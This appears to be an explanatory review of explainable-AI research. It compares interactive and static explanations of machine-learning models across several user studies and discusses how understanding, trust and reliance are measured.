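# Interactive Explanations and User Control: Do They Help People Find a Model's Defects?

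## What interactive explanations are and how their benefit is measured

An interactive explanation of a machine-learning model is one that the user can change, for example by editing an input or asking a question. A static explanation has one fixed form, such as a chart or a paragraph of text. Both come from explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of such models understandable to people. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller et al., 2019) traces the field's idea that explaining is a dialogue back to work of the late 1980s. Yet *ReasonX* (2026), which presents an interactive explanation tool, reports that few explanation methods offer any interaction.

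Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application from a woman who earns 38,000 a year, and she wants to know why. The bank could give her a list of scores: income −40, existing debt −15, years in her job +10, where a minus sign means that the item pushed the model towards refusal. These scores are called feature importance, and they measure how much each input feature influenced the model's output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found feature importance to be the most common type of explanation in the research it reviewed. Or the bank could tell her that the model would have approved the loan if she had earned 10,000 more. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

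The bank could also let her edit the form herself. When she changes her income to 42,000, the model still rejects her application, but at 48,000 it approves it. This is what-if editing, the simplest form of probing, which means deliberately changing something to see how the model responds.

From the scores she learns that income mattered, but not how much more would have been enough. The counterfactual gives her a figure, but an algorithm chose it. The open form lets her keep trying other incomes. Suppose she enters 60,000 and the model rejects her again. A sensible lending rule would not approve her at 48,000 and reject her at 60,000. She may have found a defect, meaning a systematic way in which the model goes wrong, or just one freak output, and she would have to try other applicants to know which. She would not have found this by following the advice to earn 10,000 more. But nothing in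 the form prompted her to try 60,000, and most applicants would have stopped at 48,000.

### Three kinds of interaction

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand et al., 2023) reviews 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations, and sorts the techniques by their role in explaining. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An et al., 2025) lists the nine individual actions in that scheme.

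With a selective explanation, the user chooses what to see but does not change the underlying explanation. She can open a definition, sort the features by score, or filter out those that do not interest her.

A mutable explanation lets the user change what goes into it. This category includes what-if editing, under the name "simulate", and reconfiguring, which means altering the settings that generate the explanation. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, built a tool in which people weight or exclude each feature before the software searches for counterfactuals. An applicant who cannot change her age might exclude age and get only suggestions she could act on. *ReasonX* lets the user add and withdraw constraints for much the same purpose.

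A dialogic explanation takes the form of questions and answers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), in its survey of the field, describes a system called TalkToModel that maps a typed question onto an operation that analyses the model, so the user doesn't need to know which explanation method would answer it. Users can also discuss an explanation they already have. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) studies free conversation as a way to make static explanations easier to understand.

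These categories overlap in use. A chatbot that answers "what if I earned 48,000?" runs a simulation through dialogue. Readers therefore learn little from the word "interactive" in a study's title and have to check which actions participants could take. Across the 48 studies that Bertrand and colleagues reviewed, interactive explanations made people rate the system as more useful and improved the joint performance of person and AI, but people took longer, and the results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. Because these overall findings combine interfaces as different as sortable tables and chatbots, they cannot show which actions produced these effects.

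### Control over the explanation and control over the model

The loan applicant controlled the explanation by choosing which question to put to the model, but her questions did not change the model. Control over the model is the power to change its output or behaviour, for example by correcting it. Chromik and Butz (2021) make this distinction in *Human-XAI Interaction*, a review of 91 publications. In what they call interaction as dialogue, the user inspects a model that stays the same and gradually forms an idea of how it behaves. In interaction as control, the user adjusts the model or its data until it behaves as she wants. In one of their examples, from criminal justice, designers and end users use an interface to adjust a classifier's thresholds to fit their own beliefs about fairness.

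The same action can be probing or steering, depending on its purpose. An investigator who switches off one of a model's internal features to find out what it does is probing. If she leaves it off because the answers are better that way, she is steering the model. This distinction matters for the experiments because people who can correct a system may come to like it without learning anything about how it works.

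Nauta and colleagues list twelve qualities that a good explanation can have, including correctness (whether the explanation matches what the model does), compactness and controllability. They define controllability as the extent to which a user can control, correct or interact with an explanation. They reviewed 361 papers published at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 to see how researchers had evaluated each quality. Only two papers measured controllability quantitatively. Most of the other papers that offered users any control argued for its benefits in words or showed an example.

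Even those two measured only whether the explanations got better after people had given feedback on them, not whether the people came to understand more. As Nauta and colleagues point out, the user in such a test is a component of the system. The count of two probably understates the field's work a little, because the twelve conferences leave out the main venues for research on human-computer interaction, where one would expect to find experiments on users. Still, it shows that the people who invent explanation methods have seldom checked this claim.

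### Why probing might help, and why it might not

A static explanation gives its reader a conclusion, such as that income was the main reason for a decision, which she can believe or doubt. If she can also change the inputs and see the new output, she can test that conclusion. If income really was the main reason, raising it should flip the decision and changing her address should not, and she can see whether either prediction fails.

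This is roughly how experts work when nobody tells them what to do. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which data scientists making sense of an AI system repeatedly found new cases, revised their hypotheses and updated their picture of the system. They also draw on educational research in which people learn more by doing and testing than by looking. Another argument is that no fixed explanation suits everyone. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, contrast a house seeker whose mortgage application has failed with a developer debugging the system that rejected it. They need different things from an explanation, and letting them ask questions is the simplest way to find out what those are.

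Some early practical experience also favoured interactive explanations. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* looks back on one team's work in the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The team got only limited benefits from static explanations, for instance when teaching people to identify bird species, while many other teams in the programme got better results by letting users interact. This is limited evidence, because it is a recollection about many different projects and because interactive tools often give people more information as well as more control.

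But interactive explanations take more effort to use, because a newcomer has to understand the sliders as well as the explanation. Kölmel and colleagues warn that working the tool takes attention away from the model. The newcomer may learn how to use the interface but little about why the model does what it does. They also argue, convincingly, I think, that adjusting settings is productive only for someone who already has a hypothesis to test, which a novice may not have.

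*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) raises a related concern about users exploring without guidance. They may not learn what they need, and the order in which they see explanations affects how they read them, so two users of the same tool can reach different interpretations.

People may also test only what they already believe. An applicant who is sure that income decides everything raises her income, sees the approval and stops, more certain than before. But if the model also lowers her score because of her postcode, her result fits "only income matters" and "income and postcode matter" equally well. She would have to change a field she thinks is irrelevant to tell them apart. There are many such fields, and a form with ten fields and five plausible values in each allows nearly ten million combinations.

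### What the experiments measure

Objective understanding is the share of test questions about a model's behaviour that a person answers correctly. Usually the person sees a new case, such as an applicant with a given income and debt, and predicts what the model will do with it. Self-reported understanding is how well people say they understand the model, and it can be badly off. In 2002, psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name "illusion of explanatory depth" to the belief that one understands a system better than one does. Mueller and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that asking people for an explanation can correct a shallow understanding. Probing a model could weaken the illusion if an output surprises the user, or strengthen it if they move sliders for half an hour without a surprise.

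Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, note that evaluations of interactive systems often measure satisfaction, but few test objective understanding. In a 2022 experiment on insurance by Bove and colleagues, which Kölmel and colleagues summarise, people were more satisfied with an interactive design but understood the model no better.

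Someone who can predict a model's usual behaviour may still not know where it fails. To test whether people know this, researchers ask them to name the model's regions of failure, the kinds of case it tends to get wrong, such as self-employed applicants under 25. To check the answers, the researchers need to know where the model fails. They can measure its errors on a large set of cases, or plant a fault themselves and see whether people find it. Nauta and colleagues list four papers that used a planted change in this way, compared with 27 that asked users to rate explanations on measures such as satisfaction and trust.

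In a different task, people judge whether individual outputs are faulty. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they flag. Someone who flags everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the hit rate alone doesn't show whether a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

How often a checker's flags are right also depends on the share of faulty items. If 50 of 100 outputs are faulty, a checker with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 40 faulty outputs and 10 sound ones, so four out of five of her flags are right. If only 5 are faulty, the same checker, with the same skill, flags 4 faulty outputs and 19 sound ones, and only about one flag in six is right. Plain accuracy is also misleading when faults are rare, because a person who never flags anything scores 95% when 5 of 100 outputs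 are faulty. Experiments tend to need many faulty items to get a usable number of hits, so a checker who does well in an experiment may be much less useful on a model that seldom errs.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers commonly measure it with a questionnaire. More trust is good only if the model is reliable enough to justify it, so researchers are also interested in trust calibration, the match between a person's trust in a model and the model's reliability. A loan officer who thinks a model is right nine times in ten trusts it too much if it is right three times in four.

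Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers use the idea of calibrated trust too freely. Calibration assumes that somebody knows the correct answer, but outside the laboratory often nobody does. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it lends her the money. They accept the concept for well-defined problems, which include experiments with an answer key. Their other criticism applies to those experiments too. Researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people go along with the AI.

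Reliance is what a person does with a model's advice. She can distrust a model and follow it anyway because her employer expects it, or trust it and overrule it because she knows the customer. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong. To separate following from mere agreement, an experiment can have the person answer first, then show her the advice, then let her answer again. Two fractions summarise what she does:

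- Relative AI reliance = cases in which she was first wrong, the AI was right and she switched ÷ all cases in which she was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which she was first right, the AI was wrong and she held firm ÷ all cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong.

Here is an invented set of 100 loan decisions, each with two possible answers, approve or refuse.

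| Her first answer | The AI's advice | Decisions | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 20, keeps her answer in 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Holds firm in 6, switches in 9 |

Her relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.40. Both fractions exclude the 60 decisions in which she and the AI agreed from the start, because those decisions cannot show whether the advice influenced her. She ends with 50 + 20 + 6 = 76 right answers, compared with 65 on her own and 75 for the AI alone.

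Both fractions are necessary because an officer who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while one who ignores it scores the reverse. Accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a more persuasive explanation leads our officer to switch in 24 of the 25 cases where she should, but to hold firm in only 3 of the 15 where she should. Her total rises from 76 to 77, but she now follows the AI's wrong advice in 12 of those 15 cases, up from 9. If she moves to a branch where the AI is weaker, so that she should switch in 15 cases and hold firm in 25, the persuasive explanation lowers her expected total from 72 to about 69, assuming her fractions with and without it stay the same.

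## An admissions algorithm: interactive against static explanations

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the most cited experiments in favour of interactive explanations. The researchers asked 199 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to work out how an algorithm judged applicants to a master's programme. About 70% of them said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The algorithm was a linear model, which multiplies each of an applicant's 15 attributes by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into one of four decisions, from strong reject to strong accept. The researchers trained it on 100 invented applicants, using decisions that two members of the team made by hand.

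The study compared four interfaces, each of which showed an applicant as a card with the attributes and the algorithm's decision. In the interactive versions, people could change the attributes and watch the decision update, while in the static versions they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. Each version came with or without a view of the algorithm's internals, a bar chart showing how much each attribute added to the total and where the cut-offs between decisions lay. A control group got only a list of the attributes.

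The test of objective understanding had 12 questions. In five, people predicted the decision for an applicant or picked the strongest of three applicants. In four, they chose which change would help an applicant most, for instance raising the verbal or the quantitative score on the GRE, an American admissions test, from 150 to 165. For the other three, the researchers hid the names of three attributes so that people couldn't rely on common sense, such as the assumption that better grades help. People had to say whether raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would help the applicant, hurt her or make no difference.

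| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Self-reported understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, internals shown | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Interactive, internals hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Static, internals shown | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Static, internals hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Interactive users answered about 1.5 more questions correctly than static users when they could see the algorithm's internals, and nearly 1.8 more when they could not. Cheng and colleagues put the gain at about two questions, but their regression appears to count the control group among the static users, which makes the gain look larger. Interactive users also spent over four minutes longer. Users of the static interface without internals did not do significantly better than those given the bare list,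 and even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

Self-reported understanding rose with interactivity but not with seeing the internals, even though seeing them improved people's scores. The researchers suspect that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. People who described themselves as technically literate claimed to understand the algorithm better but scored no higher on the quiz.

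### Trust stayed the same

Average trust was between 4.5 and 4.7 in every group. Cheng and colleagues conclude that neither the interface nor comprehension affected trust. The evidence on comprehension is indirect, because they compared groups and did not report whether people who scored higher on comprehension trusted the algorithm more. With about 40 people per group, they could also have missed a half-point difference in trust.

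Participants' comments help explain the result. One thought the algorithm was reliable because it considered many factors, but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Another wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. Understanding the algorithm better doesn't resolve either objection.

This result cannot be used to assess trust calibration. Whether 4.5 was too much trust or too little depends on how often the algorithm was right, and the only standard for a right decision was the judgement of two of the researchers. The experiment also did not measure reliance, which Liu, Lai and Tan later tested with interactive explanations.

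### More control or more information?

Static users without the chart saw 20 applicants, who differed in many attributes at once. If one applicant had a higher GRE score, better grades and a better decision than another, these users couldn't tell which attribute had made the difference. Interactive users could hold 14 attributes fixed and change the fifteenth. This let them see far more of the algorithm's behaviour, so their higher scores may come from the extra information rather than from control. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to give both groups the same information, as Kölmel and colleagues did in 2026.

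Static users who saw the chart could in principle have worked out the whole algorithm, because in a linear model, comparing an attribute's contribution on two cards is enough to find its weight. They still scored 1.5 points lower than interactive users with the same chart. This suggests that interaction did more than supply missing facts, though few people would do that arithmetic for 15 coloured segments of a bar.

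The paper is also unclear about whether people had access to the interface during the quiz. In one place it describes them exploring the interface and then taking the survey, but in another it refers to the time they spent using the interface to answer the quiz. If they had access, interactive users could have entered the details of an applicant from the quiz and read off the decision, so their scores may not measure what they had learned.

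A more important limitation for finding defects is that the researchers planted no fault in the algorithm and asked nobody to look for one. The closest thing to a fault was the unnamed attributes. One participant complained that these "mystery variables" had a lot of weight, which an auditor would want to know. But participants earned quiz points only for knowing which way an attribute pushed the decision, not for judging that it shouldn't count at all.

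### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how well the same people could predict a model's output and notice its mistakes. They found that being good at one does not guarantee being good at the other. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Participants could not change any inputs, so the results bear on whether understanding a model helps people detect its faults, not on whether interactivity does.

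Some people got a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used eight. Within each group, some saw the formula and some saw only the price. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. The two-feature model calculated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

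In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would give, saw its actual output, and then gave their own estimates. The last of the 12 apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000 for this apartment. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no sale price, but they were confident that the model's figure was much too high. They counted people as noticing the mistake if their own estimates were well below that figure, whether or not they understood why the model had gone wrong.

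| Model | Average error in guessing the model's price | Own estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula shown | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, formula shown | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

Seeing the formula made people much better at predicting the two-feature model's prices, but it did not help with the eight-feature model. For the unusual apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's mistaken price with either model. The group that was best at predicting the model's prices was also the one that corrected this mistake the least. A repeat with 750 people and prices a tenth as high found the same pattern.

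A person may have one of these two abilities without the other because they require different knowledge. She needs only the model's formula to predict its output, but to notice a mistake she has to compare that output with something outside the model, such as her own sense of what a small one-bedroom apartment is worth. If she works out $1,516,000 for the odd apartment, she has predicted the model's output exactly, but she can do that without realizing that the price is wrong.

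That explains why seeing the formula might not help, but not why it made people worse at noticing the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is anchoring. People who had just worked out a price of $1.5 million may have stuck close to it, while those without the formula guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout. The second is that the formula drew attention away from the apartment itself.

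The later experiments fit this account. When 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, the difference disappeared. In the last experiment, 800 people did not guess the model's price first, so they had no guess to anchor on. Those who saw the formula still priced the unusual apartment at $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for those who did not. When a message warned that the apartment's layout was unusual, both groups said $1.27 million. The warning removed the difference and skipping the guess did not, so attention seems to matter a great deal.

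The formula contained evidence of the defect. The researchers, who were looking for a weakness, saw from it that the model put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd apartment. Their participants were only trying to price apartments. An interactive version might have let participants add bathrooms to a small apartment and watch the price rise by $350,000 each time, but they would have had to think of trying it.

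For ordinary apartments, people would have made smaller errors by adopting the model's prices. Yet those who saw the two-feature formula relied on the model no more than those who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula.

### Later comparisons

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) reports an insurance experiment in which the gain in understanding did not recur. In a laboratory, 80 people who were not experts in AI or insurance advised a fictional customer on a model's price for her car insurance. Everyone saw cards showing how each feature affected her price. Half could also re-sort the cards and look up what she would pay with, for example, a different car. Separately, the researchers varied whether people got background information about insurance and the pricing system.

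People then judged 22 statements about the explanations as true or false, or said they did not know. Those who could explore got an average of 14.7 right, compared with 15.1 for those who could not. But exploration raised satisfaction from 4.1 to 4.5 on a six-point scale. Background information added 1.15 correct answers, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The study was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why its result differed from that of the admissions experiment. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the effect of exploration between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 0.7, out of 22. Interactive users in the admissions experiment gained more than 1.5 points out of 12.

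Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect little openness from insurers and so welcome any they get. That could explain the higher satisfaction, but it hardly explains why understanding did not improve, which may have more to do with the questions. Many of the statements were about Marianne's own price, such as whether a certain feature affected it, and people could check these on the static cards. The admissions quiz asked what the algorithm would do with other applicants, which people can find out by changing the inputs. The insurance tool also let people look up alternatives for only one feature at a time.

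In a more recent comparison, the benefit of interaction depended on the task. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) had 16 computer scientists at Hasselt University in Belgium study two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for clothes. Each person used a static tool and an interactive one. The static tool was a map that placed images close together if the classifier treated them alike. The interactive tool added a generative model that could draw new images for the gaps between the real ones. A user could pick two points, move a slider and, for example, watch a 7 gradually turn into a 9 while the classifier's label updated.

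One task was to explain what would have to change in an image for the classifier to label it differently. People scored an average of 63% with the static map and 90% with the interactive tool. The difference was statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from 4 to 52 percentage points, and Vanbrabant and colleagues warn that the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. As in the admissions experiment, the interactive tool also gave people information that the static map could not, here the images in between.

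The static map was sometimes clearer when people had to show where the classifier switches from one class to another, such as from coats to pullovers. Scores did not differ significantly, but the eight people who used the static map second were more confident in the answers they gave with it. The static map had tidier clusters, partly because the researchers built it from the classifier's own outputs and the interactive map from the generative model. The researchers caution that tidy clusters can make people overconfident, because the real boundary may be less clear than it looks.

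In another task, people ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region contained no real images, so the static map left it blank. The interactive tool filled it with generated images that the classifier labelled confidently. Nine of the 16 people ranked this region higher with the interactive tool than with the static map. Five of them now placed it above a region where real images of different classes overlapped, and four placed it above a region where real images clearly belonged to a single class.

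## A counterfactual tool: control tested against the same information without control

The admissions experiment did not show whether interactive users learned more because they had control or because they saw more information. Designers need to know which, because if the extra information caused the gain, they could replace the sliders with a longer static explanation.

Information alone can help. Bove, Lesot and colleagues tested explanations of a loan decision in a laboratory study with 112 people (*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, 2023). Those who got several counterfactuals scored higher on objective understanding than those who got one.

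To isolate the effect of control, Kölmel and colleagues aimed to give all groups access to the same information (informational parity). They recruited 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, nearly all of whom knew little or nothing about explanation methods. The students explored a counterfactual tool for 30 minutes and then took a test.

### How the tool generates counterfactuals

The students studied a classifier that predicts an outcome F, either 0 or 1, from five numerical features, A to E. The letters had no meaning, for the same reason that the attributes in the admissions quiz were unnamed. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial cases in which A, B and C determined F, apart from random noise. D and E depended on each other but had no influence on F. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on these cases. The students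 had to work out which features mattered.

They picked one of ten ready-made cases, all of which the model classified as 0, and could not enter their own. When they clicked a button, the tool showed ten counterfactuals, which were altered versions of the case that the model classified as 1, with a dash for every feature that had stayed the same. Clicking again produced ten more.

To find these altered cases, the researchers adapted DiCE, an open-source program whose search imitates evolution:

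1. The program starts with a population of candidate cases.
2. It gives each candidate a loss, a number that is lower for better candidates.
3. It keeps the best candidates and makes new ones by mixing the values of two candidates or changing a value at random.
4. It repeats the scoring and mixing until it has enough counterfactuals, the loss stops improving or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. It then shows the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

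In the standard version of DiCE, a search for ten counterfactuals uses a population of 100 candidates. The ten best survive each round unchanged, and pairs from the better half produce the other 90. For each feature, each offspring has a 40% chance of taking one parent's value, a 40% chance of taking the other's and a 20% chance of getting a new one.

The loss in the Karlsruhe version has two parts. A candidate that the model still classifies as 0 gets a penalty of 100, and a candidate that it classifies as 1 gets none. The other part is the weighted distance from the original case, which adds up the following amount for each of the five features:

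weight × |new value − original value| ÷ range of the feature

Dividing by the range puts the features on a common scale. A runs from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20, so a change of 10 is a tenth of A's range but half of B's. If every weight is 1, the distance cannot exceed 5, so a candidate that changes the outcome always ranks above one that does not.

To see what the settings do, take an invented model that outputs 1 when A + B − C is at least 50. The original case has A = 40, B = 10 and C = 20, which gives 30, so it is 20 below the threshold. C can range from 0 to 50.

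| Settings | Closest counterfactual | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 1 | A rises from 40 to 60 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| A excluded | C falls from 20 to 0 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| A and C excluded | None, because B can add only 10 | – |
| Weight of C lowered to 0.25 | C falls from 20 to 0 | 0.25 × 20/50 = 0.10 |

With all weights at 1, a student would mostly see A change and might not learn that C matters too until she excludes A. If she excludes both A and C, she gets an error message and can infer that B alone is not enough. Excluding D makes no difference, because changing D adds distance without bringing the case closer to a 1.

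Each feature had a slider from −5 to +5. At 0 the weight was 1, and at −5 the tool excluded the feature. Kölmel and colleagues describe the other settings in two contradictory ways. They first say, when describing the interface, that moving a slider up raises the weight and makes the feature less likely to change, but when describing the algorithm they say that +5 means a weight close to 0, which makes the feature more likely to change. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* confirms that a higher weight makes a feature harder to change, but not which way the slider moved the weight.

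The account of the algorithm is more plausible because it gives a slider that runs smoothly from +5, where features change almost freely, to −5, where they never change. Under the other account, a feature would be very likely to change at −4 but frozen at −5, and users would have good reason to be frustrated.

### Who moved the sliders

In the fixed group, every slider stayed at 0 and students could not exclude features. In the random group, the software reset the sliders at every click, giving each feature a 15% chance of being excluded and otherwise a random setting. Students in this group could see the sliders but not move them. In the user-controlled group, students set the sliders themselves. All three groups could choose among the ten cases and ask for new counterfactuals as often as they liked. Kölmel and colleagues expected the random group to understand the most, because its students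 would not have to choose settings.

In the test, students judged which features influenced F, classified three new cases and, for two more, picked the change most likely to reverse the outcome.

| Average | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Exploration score | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
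| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The exploration score counts how often a student selected a case or generated a set of counterfactuals. The frustration and mental demand scores come from a standard workload questionnaire.

Neither objective understanding nor satisfaction with the explanations differed significantly between the groups. But students with control explored twice as much as the fixed group and were more frustrated than either of the other groups. Students with control also excluded a third of the features on average, more than double the rate in the random group, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task. The random group spent the longest on each case, perhaps because students were trying to work out why the sliders had moved. The researchers conclude that control mainly changed how much people explored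 rather than what they learned from it.

The fixed group reported the highest understanding, and the user-controlled group reported significantly less. Kölmel and colleagues suggest this may be an illusion of explanatory depth, since the people with the least control thought they understood the most. The results give little support for that reading, because the fixed group did as well as the others on the test and rated its own understanding only just above the middle of the scale.

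The wording of the question may explain the difference better. Students rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", and "algorithm" could mean the classifier or the program that generated the counterfactuals. Students who had to operate the sliders had more reason to feel unsure about that program.

### How much the result rules out

Each group had only about 21 people. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of control from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6 compared with the fixed group, and from a loss of 1.3 to a gain of 0.8 compared with the random group. The gain of 1.5 points out of 12 in the admissions experiment would be 1.25 points on this scale. Control over these settings therefore probably does not produce a gain that large, though the two tests differ enough that the comparison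 is loose. A smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected, since reliably detecting a half-point difference would have required about 150 people per group.

Kölmel and colleagues point out that scores were high in every group, and they suspect that the task had too few features for control to help much. But guessing would earn about 4.7 points, assuming one point for each feature in the question about influences. The students scored only a little more than halfway between guessing and full marks, so they had room to improve.

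The random group raises a different doubt about the test. Judging by the average exploration scores, its students generated roughly 70 sets of counterfactuals each, compared with about 30 in the fixed group, and saw sets from many different settings. If this extra information did not raise their scores either, the students may have learned most of what they could from the first 30 sets, or the test may have missed what they learned later. Either way, the experiment was unlikely to show a benefit of control.

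The paper is also inconsistent about which groups received equivalent information. In the abstract, Kölmel and colleagues say all three did, but in one passage of the introduction they claim this only for the random and user-controlled groups. The narrower claim is right. In the invented example, a student with fixed weights could click many times and still mostly see A change. The fairest test of control is therefore the comparison between the user-controlled group (7.43) and the random group (7.67).

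Even these two groups did not see the same counterfactuals. A student with a good hypothesis can choose settings that are more informative than random ones, and a confused student may choose less informative ones. Psychologists deal with this problem by yoking, which pairs each learner who makes choices with a partner who sees the same sequence without choosing it.

Markant and Gureckis, in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared such pairs in an experiment on learning categories. Performance depended on both the learner's role in collecting the information and the structure of the problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage Markant and Gureckis found for active learners in an abstract task. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* compared children aged 20 to 23 months who chose which objects to hear named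 with both a random and a yoked group. Choosing gave the children no detectable advantage.

The Karlsruhe study had no yoked group, which would have seen the same counterfactuals as the participants with control but not chosen the settings. Comparing the two groups would have shown whether choosing the settings helps. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that testing their own ideas helped participants but working the sliders hindered them just as much.

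The experiment also had no group without any control. Even the fixed group chose its cases and asked for new counterfactuals, so its explanation was interactive by the usual definition. The experiment therefore tested whether more control helps people who already have some.

### A menu of questions against a full report

Mindlin and colleagues compared an interactive explanation with a static one that gave at least as much information. Participants learned to predict whether a random forest would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. The static group got a written report with all the explanations at once. The interactive group got the same kinds of explanation, but only by picking questions from a menu, such as which attributes had the biggest impact or what would happen if one of them changed.

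Before and after using the interactive tool or reading the report, participants predicted the model's output for the same set of people. The analysis covered 107 participants. The groups did equally well at first, but afterwards the interactive group scored significantly higher (p = 0.004). Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen interactive user would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. Self-reported understanding and confidence did not differ between the groups.

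More information cannot explain this gain, because the readers of the report had all of it. But they may have skipped parts of the report. The menu showed answers in small portions, and people might have learned just as much if the software had chosen the portions for them.

The researchers also excluded 93 of the 200 people they recruited. One reason for exclusion was justifying an answer with an attribute that had no effect on the model, which is a sign of poor understanding. If one format led more people to make that mistake, the exclusions could have distorted the comparison.

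The two experiments gave people different kinds of control, so their results do not contradict each other. Anyone can pick a question from a menu, but the sliders are useful only to someone with a hypothesis to test. This could explain why control helped in only one experiment, although the models, participants and tests also differed.

Within the interactive group, the 15 people who improved most tended to ask first which attributes mattered and then what would happen if a particular one changed. The 15 who improved least more often started by asking about a change to a single attribute. The first order may have helped, or more careful people may have chosen it. Both groups rated the questions about changing a single attribute as the least useful.

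### Guided controls

Kölmel and colleagues recommend guiding people instead of just giving them more settings. An interface could explain what an action would test, start from sensible defaults, reveal further options gradually and suggest what-if questions that lead people to informative cases. The researchers did not test any of these ideas.

*Explanation Navigator* comes closest to a test, although it measured people's understanding of an explanation, not of the model. In interviews with nine people, simply offering more explanations did not reliably correct misreadings. One participant kept treating the features that changed in a counterfactual as the important ones, even after reading the feature-importance scores. The invented model above shows why this is a mistake. A point of A counts as much as a point of C, but A changes first because its range is wider.

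The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw either feature-importance scores or a chart of how the model's output changes as one feature varies. A third of them got only the explanation, while the others also questioned one of two chatbots about it. When a question went beyond the explanation, the limited chatbot said why the explanation could not answer it, and the full chatbot also showed one that could. All participants took the ten-question test without a chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was that the explanation did not provide the answer.

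| Correct answers | No chatbot | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance scores | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Chart of one feature at a time | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Among people who saw the scores, accuracy also rose on the questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the full one. So people with the full chatbot had learned to tell which questions the explanation could answer, rather than just to answer "cannot tell" more often. However, the groups did not receive the same information, because the full chatbot supplied additional explanations as well as guidance. Its users also spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot.

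### Defects that a counterfactual search can miss

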